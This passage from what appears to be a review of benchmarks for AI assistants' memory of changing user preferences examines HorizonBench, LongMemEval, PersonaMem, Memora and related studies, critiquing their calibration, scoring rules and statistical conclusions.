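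Even this limited form of interaction affected the results. Cheng and colleagues tested ten memory configurations live, all running on GPT-4.1-mini, and then retested them on conversations that GPT-4.1 had held with the same users. On their memory scale, 0 is random guessing and 1 is the result with perfect knowledge of the user's state. The best configuration in the live test scored 0.291, but fell to 0.253 and fourth place on GPT-4.1's conversations. The ranking of eight models without a separate memory system changed less, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 0.269 to 0.204.

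Many of the configurations scored within a few hundredths of each other, so some of the changes in order may be due to chance. The preferences were identical in both tests, so the comparison shows only that an assistant's memory can work differently on its own conversations, not how much a score would change if the assistant could influence the user's tastes. Cost is hardly an obstacle to live testing, since simulating one user with GPT-4.1 cost about $0.17, compared with about $13 for running GPT-4.1 as that user's assistant.

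LifeSim gives the assistant slightly more influence. Its simulated user remembers informative replies and reacts negatively to a new one that is too similar to them. LifeSim then estimates the user's emotion and determines whether the user continues the conversation. An assistant that kept recommending lentils could annoy Nadia into leaving, but her profile would still contain the same taste for lentils in the next scenario.

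To let the assistant change a preference, a simulator would need a rule for when a reply changes it, and would have to record the new value at once. AMemGym's answer key could probably accommodate this, since it already contains separate answers for different combinations of values. Comparing assistants fairly would be harder. Two assistants could start with the same Nadia, but her preferences could change more with one than with the other, and the assistant whose Nadia had changed less would have the easier test. An assistant could then raise its score by never suggesting anything new.

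## How simulated change compares with change in real people

Most of the rules for changing a simulated user's preferences are guesses about how people behave. HorizonBench is a partial exception. In it, a life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, and Li and colleagues support this setting with repeated surveys of real people. They released the surveys with the benchmark.

### Ratings before and after an event

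The 160 participants completed seven surveys over 13 weeks, about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. These covered features of food and surroundings, such as spiciness and crowding, and values, such as helping others at personal sacrifice. Participants also described a new event they expected within two weeks, chose six preferences relevant to it and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the six again. The released data contain 83,024 ratings.

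To estimate how often an event changes someone's preferences, Li and colleagues used 470 events that had taken place or were underway and had all six ratings. For event $e$, let $K_e(c)$ be the number of ratings that moved by at least $c$ points in either direction. The event counts as a change if

$$2 \le K_e(c) \le 5.$$

With $c = 3$, 17.5% of the events (about 82) count, and the 95% interval is 13.2% to 21.9%. In those events, the ratings that crossed the threshold moved by an average of 3.64 points.

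| Smallest move that counts | Events with two to five such moves | Average number of such moves in those events | Average size of those moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 |

The result depends heavily on the threshold. Li and colleagues chose three points to capture large changes, which is reasonable for a generator that replaces one preference with a clearly different one. But three points is also the only threshold in the table that gives a rate near 15%, and a two-point threshold would have made the 15% setting look far too low. An earlier version of their paper already used that setting and the same 4,245 questions, and described the benchmark as coming before longitudinal human data. The surveys therefore look more like a later check on the setting than the source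 of it.

The average of 3.64 points is less informative than it seems because it includes only changes of at least three points. It also can't be compared directly with the changes HorizonBench's generator makes. When a rating falls from 7 to 4, a person has gone from strong liking to indifference, while HorizonBench might replace a preference for stories with a preference for step-by-step plans.

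### Did the events cause the changes?

People often give a different number when they rate the same thing twice. Suppose each of the six ratings has a probability $q$ of moving by three points or more for reasons unrelated to the event, and that the ratings move independently. The share of events that count as changes would then be

$$1 - (1-q)^6 - 6q(1-q)^5 - q^6,$$

which equals 17.5% when $q$ is about 0.13. If roughly one rating in eight wanders that far in two weeks anyway, the events need not have had any effect.

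Independent noise may not explain all of the change. If large moves were independent, with $q = 0.13$, the events that count would average 2.2 large moves each, but the participants' events averaged 2.61. Large moves would cluster like this if an event changed several preferences at once, but also if a few participants rated everything erratically.

The data could probably settle this. The 52 recurring preferences provide up to 49,920 two-week changes, enough to estimate how often ratings move by three points when nobody has linked them to an event. Events that participants cancelled or postponed would provide another comparison, because if ratings moved just as much when a planned trip was cancelled, the trip itself could hardly be the cause. The calibration appendix reports neither comparison, and Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of their main estimate.

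Planned events also differ from many of the events in HorizonBench, such as a restaurant burning down or a relationship ending. A person may sign up for a pottery class because she has already come to prefer quiet evenings, so the first rating would come too late to capture that change. An unexpected event such as a fire might well change preferences more than a planned one. On the other hand, participants chose the six preferences for their relevance to the event, so these were presumably more likely to change than six chosen at random. The surveys also asked about other significant life events, but the calibration uses only the planned ones.

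Two weeks is too short to tell a lasting change from a passing one. Someone just back from a beach holiday may rate beaches 7, then go back to rating them 4 a month later. In HorizonBench, a new value lasts until another event replaces it. Participants rated the preferences tied to earlier events again in later surveys, so the data could show how many changes lasted, but the calibration uses only the first follow-up.

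The participants were also unusual in that all but one of the 160 were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The released records include only people who completed every survey, and those with the most disrupted lives may have been the least likely to do so. None of the 13 categories of recurring preferences is specifically about how an assistant should write its replies, although Mei Ling Chen's test question depends on that.

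### Writing that stays too even

A real person's writing also changes over the years, and an assistant might use a change of tone as a clue that something else has changed. Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, tested whether language models reproduce such changes. They collected 6,086 academic abstracts, Reddit posts and news articles that 412 people wrote between 2012 and 2024. For each document, they had DeepSeek V1, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku write another with the same topic keywords and length. In one condition, the models wrote each document independently, and in the other, they received summaries of what they had written for that author in previous years.

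Cao and colleagues represented each document in three ways: by vocabulary, by meaning, and by 20 features covering signs of personality, sentiment and readability. They averaged each author's documents by year, measured the distance between consecutive years, and added up the distances. When the models wrote independently, the results were as follows.

| Representation | Share of authors whose writing moved further than the model's |
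|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 20% to 33% |
| Meaning | 75% to 85% |
| Personality, sentiment and readability | 76% to 97% |

The models varied their wording more than people did but changed less in what they wrote and how they came across. Giving them summaries of their earlier work made little difference.

The total distance does not show whether an author developed in a particular direction. Someone who alternates between two styles every year covers as much distance as someone who moves steadily from one style to another. The 100 academics also have only 500 abstracts over five years, or one per person per year. For these academics, the distance between two years is the distance between two abstracts, so it may reflect ordinary differences between papers.

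Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish people from models, using only how irregularly the 20 features changed. If $\Delta f_t$ is the size of the change in feature $f$ from year $t$ to the next, its irregularity is

$$\mathrm{CV}(f) = \frac{\mathrm{std}(\Delta f_1, \ldots, \Delta f_T)}{\mathrm{mean}(\Delta f_1, \ldots, \Delta f_T)}.$$

The classifier was right 94% of the time. Answering "model" every time would have scored 75%, because there were three model-written series for every human one. The classifier recognized 81% of the human series. With equal numbers of human and model-written series, it scored between 91% and almost 100%, depending on the model. Average sentence length was the most useful feature, but accuracy stayed above 90% without the features for length and readability.

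This measure depends on how evenly an author's writing changes from year to year, not on how much it changes. An author whose sentences grew by five words every year would score zero, while one whose sentences hardly changed except in one year would score highly. The 94% is therefore good evidence that these models' writing changes with unnatural regularity, but it does not measure how much less their writing changes than real people's.

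Neither result is direct evidence about simulated preferences. Nadia could switch from asking for lentil recipes to asking for steak recipes without changing her tone, and her tone could change after a bad month without any effect on her diet. The models in this study also had no persona with dated life events, whereas most generators of changing users supply both the events and the new preferences. Yearly averages are weak evidence about a six-month history. The models also received the topics of the human documents in their original order, so some of the change in meaning in the models' text came from the human documents.

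The study suggests that a simulated user's language may offer fewer clues than a real person's. A generator can record that Nadia is exhausted by her new job, but if her messages stay as long and cheerful as before, the assistant has to rely on what she says about the job. Some generators pass a summary from one session to the next, but this would probably not be enough to solve the problem. Fuller records or newer models might do better, since Cao and colleagues tested only compressed summaries and three models that their developers have since replaced.

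### Variation within a person and between people

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the variation in people's behavior comes from lasting differences between people and how much from differences within the same person. Li and colleagues cite this work's findings as a reason to give simulated users changing states rather than fixed traits.

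Harry and colleagues took three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 users, each post from a different community. They extracted features from every post in two ways, then had GPT-4o use these to fill in personality and other questionnaires as if it were the post's author. This produced scores on 26 scales. They treated a score as the sum of a stable trait $\tau$, a state $\sigma$ that depends on the situation, and measurement error $\epsilon$. The share of variance between people is

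$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tau) + \mathrm{Var}(\sigma) + \mathrm{Var}(\epsilon)}.$$

It came to 26% or 28%, depending on the method of extraction, which leaves 72% to 74% within the person.

The larger share includes measurement error, possibly a great deal of it. The two methods' scores for the same post on the same scale had an average correlation of only 0.06. Harry and colleagues point out that the methods agreed much better on the overall shape of a post's profile, with an average correlation of 0.71, but that could happen if some scales run higher than others for everybody.

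The 26% might also be little more than a product of the sample size. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the users' averages inflate the share between people. A standard calculation corrects for this, so the remark suggests that theirs may not. If it doesn't, and every score were pure noise with variance $v$, the averages of three posts would still vary by $v/3$, and the apparent share between people would be

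$$\frac{v/3}{v/3 + v} = 25\%.$$

Harry and colleagues argue that noise would have given more varied results across the 26 scales. But with 1,667 users, noise would put nearly every scale close to 25%, and the first method's results do range from 25% to 27%.

Another of their findings has the same weakness. They sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 5.3% of users had all three posts in the same type, while 50.7% had posts in three different types. Sorting the posts at random into six equally large types would give 2.8% and 55.6%, and unequal types would bring these figures closer to the observed ones.

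The scores contain some signal, because they differed between communities as Harry and colleagues had predicted. For example, posts in a personal finance community scored higher on achievement. Their main result is also consistent with earlier research. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) cites decades of personality studies in which the same person's behavior varied more from moment to moment than people varied from each other. Behavior therefore probably varies a lot within a person, but the 72% to 74% figure is too uncertain for a generator to use as a target.

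Even a reliable figure would not measure how often preferences change, because behavior can vary with the situation while preferences stay the same. LifeSim comes closer to simulating this than HorizonBench does.

Harry and Feng found that simulators with fixed personas behaved almost the same in every situation, while real people varied far more. They tried choosing an identity, such as parent or employee, for each situation before the model wrote anything. This brought the variation closer to that of real people on all five personality traits tested. But neither method reproduced how a particular individual responds to a particular situation, and the signal for this was close to zero.

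They also offer a proof, under two assumptions, that no fixed persona, however detailed, can reproduce such individual responses. This seems to have limited practical importance, because a persona could state that Nadia is formal with clients and jokes with her brother, and a model could follow both instructions without any change to the persona. Their own design chooses the identity from stored facts about the person and the current situation, so it uses much the same information as such a persona would.

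### Which features of human change the generators capture

HorizonBench is reasonably close to the participants on one feature, the share of events after which several ratings had changed a lot. It is unknown how much of that change the events caused.

HorizonBench omits the smaller changes, which were much more common. Two to five ratings moved by at least one point after 69.6% of events, although noise must account for many of these moves. PersonaMem-Evo and DynamicMem include partial changes, but neither bases their frequency on measurements of people. HorizonBench also never changes just one preference after an event. The 17.5% figure doesn't measure how common such events are in real people, because the counting rule leaves out events with only one large move. A benchmark without single-preference changes cannot test whether an assistant revises too much, for example by assuming that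 Nadia's new job has changed her taste in music when it has changed only which recipes she prefers.

Nobody seems to have measured whether preferences that are linked in HorizonBench change together in real people. The participants picked the six preferences for each event themselves, so a cluster of changes shows only that the preferences had an event in common.

Nobody seems to have measured how people reveal a change in preference to an assistant, either. The surveys contain ratings but no conversations, so they can't show whether someone who has stopped liking spicy food would announce it, ask for milder recipes without explanation, or never raise the subject. Researchers would need to collect people's ratings and their conversations with an assistant over the same months to find out whether real people are more like the users in HorizonBench, who mention the cause of a change, or those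 in DynamicMem, who announce nothing.

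## Testing updates that the user states

A benchmark can have the user announce every change, so its makers don't need to settle how people usually reveal one. In the standard test, an early session contains one value of a fact, the user replaces it in a later session, and the assistant has to answer a question about the current value. Benchmark makers use the term "knowledge update" for a change that the assistant should pick up from the history.

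### Four questions about one history

Suppose Nadia says in January that she lives in Leeds, in March that she has moved to Bristol for a job, and in August that she has moved to Bath for some quiet. A benchmark could include four kinds of question about these moves, each asked in September.

| Subject | Question | Correct answer | Is the August session enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | Where do I live? | Bath | Yes |
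| Previous value | Where did I live before that? | Bristol | Only if she mentioned Bristol again |
| Reason for a change | Why did I leave Leeds? | For a job | No |
| Whole sequence | Where have I lived this year, in order? | Leeds, Bristol, Bath | No |

A high score on questions about the current value is weak evidence that an assistant can answer the other three kinds. An assistant that overwrites each city with the next one could report where Nadia lives now but not where she lived before. One that stores all three cities without dates might list them all but fail to identify the current one.

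### LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions

Of the 500 questions in *LongMemEval*, 78 are about knowledge updates. According to *Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026), each of these comes with two dated evidence sessions, and the later session changes a fact from the earlier one.

*From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) reproduces the LLM judge's instructions. For standard questions, a reply fails if it contains only part of the required information, but the instructions for knowledge updates omit this rule. The judge also accepts a reply that gives the old value alongside the new one. This is sensible for a question such as "Where do I live?", because "You moved from Bristol to Bath" is a good answer.

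Not all of the 78 questions ask for the current value. In item e66b632c, the user reports a personal best of 27:45 for a charity 5K in April 2023, then a new best of 26:30 in July. On 25 August, the user asks for their *previous* personal best, so the answer key has the April time.

The company Vectorize has published the reply that its memory system, Hindsight, gave to this item. The reply gives 26:30 as the most recent personal best, then mentions that this beat the previous record of 27:45. The judge marked it correct because it includes 27:45. The reasoning published with the reply shows that the system had selected 26:30 as the time to report.

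A user would still learn the right time from this reply, so marking it correct isn't absurd. But the mark is weak evidence that the system understood the question, because a system that always gave both times would pass whether the user asked for the current record or the previous one.

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 87% of the 500 questions correctly from the evidence sessions alone, and 61% when it had to find those sessions in a history of about 115,000 tokens. These figures combine every type of question, so they don't show how well the model handled updates. In trials of commercial assistants, ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the conversation went on, while Coze often failed to record facts that the user mentioned only in passing.

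Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, reports separate scores for the 78 update questions. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of them correctly when it could read the evidence sessions in full. It made only six errors, and Patel notes that the judge was too strict on a few replies in the study, such as "over 25" where the key has "25". A strong model can therefore nearly always find the right value when given both sessions.

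### Updating a set of notes

Patel also tested the model when it couldn't go back to the sessions. The model read them one at a time and rewrote its notes after each one, keeping them to at most 300 characters, or about 50 words. It then answered from the notes alone.

| Model | Evidence sessions in full | Notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

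With notes, GPT-5.4 got 13 questions wrong that it had answered correctly from the full sessions, and only one the other way round.

Patel then gave GPT-4.1 mini longer histories for 25 of the questions. It answered 17 correctly (68%) with about two sessions of history, but only seven (28%) with about 48. Raising the limit on the notes in proportion to the longer history, to about 7,150 characters, didn't change the total, because four answers became correct and four others became incorrect.

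The fall is large enough to take seriously even with 25 questions. The result for the longer notes is much less certain, because with so few questions the test could easily miss a real gain of 20 percentage points. Patel's conclusion that a bigger memory doesn't fix the problem is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

The fall also seems to have little to do with updating. The extra sessions are filler and add no further changes to the fact in question. In both failures that Patel quotes from the first experiment, the model seems to have lost the fact altogether. Asked where Rachel had moved, for example, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. Notes that lose Rachel's new home would presumably also lose facts that never changed, but Patel reports no comparison with them.

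In the test with longer histories, a program marked the answers instead of an LLM judge. It splits a correct answer such as "25 minutes and 50 seconds" at the "and" and accepts either half, so a reply with the wrong minutes could pass. Like the judge in the 5K item, it also wrongly allows a reply to pass just because the correct value appears somewhere in it. These faults probably affected all three conditions about equally, so they matter more for the absolute scores than for the fall in scores.

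### PersonaMem's questions about changed preferences

PersonaMem, by Jiang and colleagues, separately tests three of the four subjects in Nadia's table. Some questions test whether the assistant acknowledges the user's latest preference, others whether it can trace how the preference developed, and others whether it remembers the reasons for a change.

Every question is multiple-choice, and the assistant selects the most suitable of several replies. It can't pass by naming both the old and the new preference, as Hindsight named both running times, unless one of the options does so. But choosing a good reply is easier than writing one, because the right option may remind the assistant of a change it would otherwise have missed.

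Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models, including GPT-4.5 and o1, answered only about half of the questions correctly. That figure covers all seven question types, including recall of facts that never changed. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) count an average of only 1.2 updates or deletions before each PersonaMem question, and a maximum of three. If a preference has changed only once, an assistant that remembers both values but not their order will still pick the current one half the time by guessing.

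### Memora's penalty for outdated values

Uddin and colleagues created Memora to test histories with many more changes. Its ten invented users have histories lasting a week, a month or a quarter of a year. In the quarter-long histories, the generator performs an average of 1,171 operations on each user's record of preferences, activities and goals. Of these operations, 18% update an item and 19% delete one. Three language models check each conversation against the planned operation and reject it if it contains extra facts about the user. The users have about 22 sessions a day, which is implausibly many.

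Each of the 600 questions has presence criteria, which specify what the reply must include, and forgetting criteria, which specify the outdated information it must leave out. Three other language models vote on whether the reply meets each criterion.

The score is called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, or FAMA. If MPA is the share of presence criteria that the reply meets and FAA is the share of forgetting criteria that it meets, then

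$$\text{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{MPA} - \lambda(1 - \text{FAA})\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_f}{N_p + N_f},$$

where $N_p$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of presence and forgetting criteria for that question.

Suppose Nadia has just moved to Bristol and asks for a short profile of herself for a lunch club. The profile should say that she lives in Bristol, works as a surveyor and is vegetarian. It should leave out her old home in Leeds and her old job as an estate agent. These give three presence criteria and two forgetting criteria, so $\lambda = 2/5 = 0.4$.

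| Profile | MPA | FAA | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol, surveyor, vegetarian | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same, with Leeds as a second address | 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 |
| Leeds instead of Bristol, the rest correct | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.47 |

Without the penalty, the first two profiles would both get full marks.

The penalty is milder than it looks. If a reply meets $m$ presence criteria and repeats $v$ outdated items, the formula simplifies to

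$$\text{FAMA} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{m}{N_p} - \frac{v}{N_p + N_f}\right).$$

Leaving out a current fact lowers the FAMA score by $1/N_p$, while repeating an outdated one lowers it by only $1/(N_p + N_f)$. An assistant that can't tell whether Nadia lives in Leeds or Bristol would therefore do better to name both, which loses 0.20, than to guess one at random, which loses 0.27 on average. FAMA reduces the reward for reciting every value the user has ever mentioned, but doesn't remove it.

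The score can also be too harsh. A profile saying that Nadia "recently moved from Leeds to Bristol" would be accurate and perhaps useful for starting a conversation at lunch. It might still lose 0.2, depending on how the criterion was worded and how strictly the judges read it. *LongMemEval*'s judge would accept the same sentence.

Uddin and colleagues tested four language models and six memory systems. The language models received as much of the history as they could take in at once. The table gives average scores out of 100, for the language models without extended reasoning.

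| Task | Models, one week | Models, one quarter | Memory systems, one week | Memory systems, one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering stored items | 24.8 | 20.3 | 57.3 | 29.0 |
| Recommending something | 48.4 | 49.7 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Reasoning over several items | 6.0 | 4.1 | 17.6 | 5.2 |

The memory systems were clearly better than the language models at remembering over a week, even though they all ran on GPT-4o mini and the language models included the much newer GPT-5.2. By the end of a quarter, the memory systems had lost about half of their memory score and most of their reasoning score. Recommendation scores fell less, probably because many suggestions can suit the same user.

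The penalty reduced the memory systems' scores by about 12% over a week and about 29% over a quarter. These systems seem to have relied more on outdated information as it piled up. For the language models, the penalty shrank over the same period, but Uddin and colleagues attribute this to histories that no longer fitted into the models' context windows, since a model can't repeat an old preference that is missing from its input.

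However, most of the 75 errors that Uddin and colleagues examined had causes other than superseded values. They looked at 25 errors per task, all made by the memory system that performed best on that task. Retrieving only some of the required items caused 18 of the 25 errors in remembering and all 25 in reasoning. In recommendations, 16 of the 25 came from outdated preferences, such as suggesting a historical biography to a user who had switched to contemporary fiction. A low total score on Memora therefore does not directly measure how often a system uses superseded values.

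### Questions about the previous value

Memora penalizes any use of superseded values, so a system that deleted them would do well on FAMA. Spencer, by contrast, includes separate questions about the current and previous values of the same facts. In the comparison described earlier, keeping old values in prose led to 79 correct answers out of 81, compared with 72 for keeping separate dated records.

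These totals come from 27 questions, each asked three times, so the difference of seven answers could come from as few as three questions. The two systems also differ in more than how they store an old value. The score of 79 appears to belong to Spencer's layered system, which answered 121 of 123 update questions correctly, including all 42 about current values. It combines a prose summary with a search of the same kind of dated records that the other system uses. It may have done better because of the prose history, because a language model had tidied the summary, or because it read more text for each question.

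Spencer's explanation, that separate records put old values back in front of the model that writes the answer, is still plausible. A model can hardly misread "Lives in Bristol, previously Leeds", but it has to put two dated records in order first. A builder of a memory system could test this by giving the same model the same facts in both forms. Both systems kept the past much better than a window of only the most recent events, which led to 44 correct answers out of 81.

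### Would the latest mention be enough?

An assistant could try to pass these tests by finding every statement about the fact and giving the value in the latest one. This latest-mention rule doesn't require understanding why the value changed or how long it held.

On some tests, an assistant only needs to find the last mention of a fact. Patel wrote a program that produces short histories with explicit updates, such as a user who gets a Mazda, then a Kia, then a Lexus, and finally asks what car they drive now. Leading models scored 100% when they could read the whole history. Patel believes they simply looked for the last mention, which would give the right answer every time.

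Duggal and colleagues tested a version of the rule on *LongMemEval*. They retrieved four of the user's messages for each question and tried several ways of giving them to flan-t5-large, a small and rather old model. One included all four messages with their dates, and another kept only those from the latest session.

| What the model received | Update questions (78) | Questions about time and order (133) |
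|---|---|---|
| All four messages, no dates | 41% | 21% |
| All four messages, with dates | 55% | 32% |
| Only those from the latest session | 60% | 26% |

Keeping only the latest session worked best for updates, though it beat dated messages by just four questions. It did worse on questions about time and order because these often need the earlier session too. Across both types of question combined, three much larger models answered 59% to 66% correctly with dated messages and 41% to 45% with only the latest session. Duggal and colleagues don't report these models' results for updates separately, so it isn't clear whether they also did better on updates with only the latest session.

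This test also made the rule easier to follow than it would be in practice, because the histories contained only evidence sessions. In a full history, the latest session is usually about something else, and the latest mention of a fact can be months old. Spencer's window of recent events, for example, contained enough to answer only 9 of 42 questions about current preferences, presumably because users had often last mentioned the preference before the window began.

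Finding that mention is harder than choosing the latest one. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tests systems that label each statement with a key, such as "home city", so that a new value can replace an old one with the same key. It uses the 32 update questions whose old and new answers appear word for word in the sessions. A small language model assigned 1,025 different keys to 1,198 messages, and the old and new values did not receive the same key in any of the 32 questions. Matching messages by similarity also worked poorly for Duggal and colleagues, whose method identified the right message as the current version in only 23% of update questions.

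Even with perfect matching, several kinds of question defeat the rule.

| What the user says | Question | Latest mention gives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5K record of 27:45, then one of 26:30 | What was my previous record? | 26:30 | 27:45 |
| "I've moved to Bristol," then "I lived in Leeds when I learned to drive" | Where do I live? | Leeds | Bristol |
| "I work in Leeds," then "I start in Bristol next Monday" | Where do I work today? | Bristol | Leeds, until Monday |
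| "I have a cat," then "I have a dog" | What pets do I have? | A dog | A cat and a dog |
| "I'm vegetarian," then "I'm having steak, just this once" | What is my usual diet? | Meat | Vegetarian |
| "I'm training for a marathon," then "I've dropped that plan" | What am I training for? | A marathon, if the rule looks only for values | Nothing |

*LongMemEval* contains the first kind of question, and the deletions in Memora resemble the last. The cat and the dog, like the allergy and the cold in Spencer's study, don't exclude each other. For such cases, *MEMOIR* (2026) instructs a language model to compare an older entry with a newer one. The newer entry replaces the older one only if both are about the same fact and the older one is out of date. Otherwise, the system keeps both.

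Such a check would not help with the 5K record, because the two times do conflict as values of the current record, and a system that dropped the older one would lose the answer. *MoM* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to drop a message when the question arrives. It asks a language model whether two similar messages with different dates give different values for what the user wants to know, and drops the earlier message if they do. That should work well when the user wants the current value, but it could remove the message the assistant needs when the user asks for the previous one.

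Benchmark makers can find out how difficult their questions are by applying the latest-mention rule to the correct evidence and publishing its score. They could also ask for both the current and the previous value from the same history, and give credit only when both answers are right and neither lists every value. The latest-mention rule would fail every such pair of questions.

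## Testing changes that the user only implies

When a user only implies a change, an assistant may have no newer statement to find. For example, after Nadia mentions the long hours in her new job, her earlier request for an elaborate recipe may be out of date, but she hasn't made a new one. The assistant has to judge whether the long hours changed what she wants and, if so, what she wants now.

### What HorizonBench counts

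Li and colleagues test this kind of judgment in HorizonBench. The November 2026 version has 4,245 questions about 360 users. Each question follows a history of about 163,000 tokens and offers five replies to the user's latest message. The replies express different values of one preference, such as a story, a set of quick tips or a step-by-step plan. The correct reply fits the user's current preference.

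In 59% of the questions, the preference has changed since the user first expressed it. If the history contains the superseded value, one of the wrong replies expresses it. Li and colleagues call this reply the pre-evolution distractor, and they use two measures besides accuracy:

- The **distractor rate** is the share of wrong answers that choose the superseded preference. If wrong answers fell evenly on the four wrong options, it would be 25%.
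- The **gap** is accuracy on changed preferences minus accuracy on unchanged ones.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and every question about a changed preference includes the superseded one among its options.

| | Changed preference | Unchanged preference |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600 | 400 |
| Correct answers | 150 | 112 |
| Wrong answers that choose the superseded preference | 131 | – |
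| Other wrong answers | 319 | 288 |

The model answers correctly 25% of the time on changed preferences and 28% of the time on unchanged ones, a gap of −3 points. It chooses the old preference in 131 of its 450 wrong answers about changed preferences, a distractor rate of 29.1%.

Li and colleagues tested 25 models and found a mean accuracy of 26.3%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The mean distractor rate was 29.2%, and every model's rate was above 25%. Every model also did worse on changed preferences, by an average of 2.7 points. Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what the user prefers now are separate capabilities, and that current models lack the second.

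### Most errors have another cause

The effect is consistent but small. In the example, an even spread would put about 112 wrong answers on the superseded preference, only 19 fewer than the model gave. To estimate how many errors come from relying on it, suppose that a share $f$ of wrong answers do so and the rest are spread evenly over the four wrong options. The distractor rate $D$ is then

$$D = f + \frac{1-f}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{D - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

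For $D = 29.2\%$, $f$ is 5.6%, or about 25 of the 450 errors. The estimate is rough because the wrong options are unlikely to be equally attractive, but it leaves the great majority of errors unexplained.

An assistant that remembered the first preference a user expressed on each subject and always chose the matching reply would get every unchanged preference right and every changed one wrong. It would score 41.5%, higher than 22 of the 25 models. Most of these models usually choose the wrong reply even when nothing has changed, which is a more basic problem than failing to update.

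Part of that problem comes from how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if five models all answered it incorrectly without the full history. Five independent guessers would all miss about a third of the questions ($0.8^5 \approx 33\%$), but only 9.4% of the 45,006 candidates survived. The models must often have found the correct reply without the full history, and the surviving questions are ones in which another reply looked better. This explains how GPT-5 could score 15.4% on preferences that never changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can push scores below chance, and they therefore rely on the distractor rate and the gap.

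A looser filter, which kept questions that at least three of the five models missed, raised mean accuracy to 38.9%. The gap was still 2.5 points, so the strict filter did not create it. But changed and unchanged preferences appear in different questions, which may differ in difficulty for other reasons. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the same preference twice, once an hour before a scripted event changes it and again at the end.

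### Which histories produce the effect

The distractor rate depends heavily on which language model wrote the history.

| Model that wrote the histories | Questions | Gap | Distractor rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | −2.9 points | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | −2.8 points | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | −2.5 points | 24.6% |

The gap is similar for all three sets of histories, but only o3's set has a distractor rate well above 25%. In the other two sets, which make up more than three-quarters of the benchmark, the superseded preference accounts for about the share of wrong answers expected from an even spread.

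This also limits what can be concluded from four further tests in which the rate was much higher. It was 47.7% when the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, 54.3% with the looser filter, 49.7% when Li and colleagues rewrote the conversations to state preferences outright, and 58.8% when they rewrote them to give only hints. Both rewrites used o3's histories, and the other two tests probably did too. The two-week test covers 120 users, the number that each model wrote. The looser-filter test has 3,628 questions, whereas a looser filter on the whole benchmark would keep more than the original 4,245. The tests suggest that models are strongly drawn to the superseded preference in o3's histories, but they probably don't show the same for other histories.

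A model may also wrongly choose a superseded preference simply because the user once mentioned it. The user may never have mentioned the other wrong values, which a language model proposed as contrasts. A model that picked whatever seemed familiar could therefore exceed 25% without judging the event. A useful control would be a wrong option that the user had mentioned in another context.

However, familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the new value is usually familiar too. It can appear in conversations after the life event, and in about two-thirds of the histories it appears more often than the old value. These later appearances should make the question easier, but for two of the three sets, accuracy was lower when the new value was more frequent than the old one.

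| Model that wrote the histories | Accuracy when the old value is more frequent | Accuracy when the new value is more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.3% | 25.5% |

Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' choices hardly depend on how often a value appears. Another possible explanation is the filter. The instructions for the five filter models allow for some intermediate conversations as well as the current one. If the new value was visible in those conversations and all five models still rejected the matching reply, some other feature of the reply may have led them to reject it. Questions with frequent new values would then be unusually hard, regardless of what the tested model had inferred about the user.

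### One sentence that states the change

The best evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion comes from a smaller test with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues reduced the history to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that expressed the new preference. They then added a sentence in which the user says her preference changed after the event and names the new preference.

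| History | Median length | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 117,000 tokens | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 5,300 tokens | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, with the change stated | 5,300 tokens | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help either model, so trouble finding the evidence cannot explain most of their errors. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon (3 to 19). The gains were 24 and 16 points on histories written by Gemini 3 Flash, so they did not depend on using o3's histories.

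The evidence is convincing for GPT-6 Astra. On the 195 questions with control sentences, an irrelevant remark about clearing out an email inbox barely changed its score, while a paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming its value raised it by 16.9 points. The evidence is weaker for Gemini 4 Argon. The email remark raised its score by 4.6 points and the paraphrase by only 6.7, so much of its gain might have come from adding any sentence at all.

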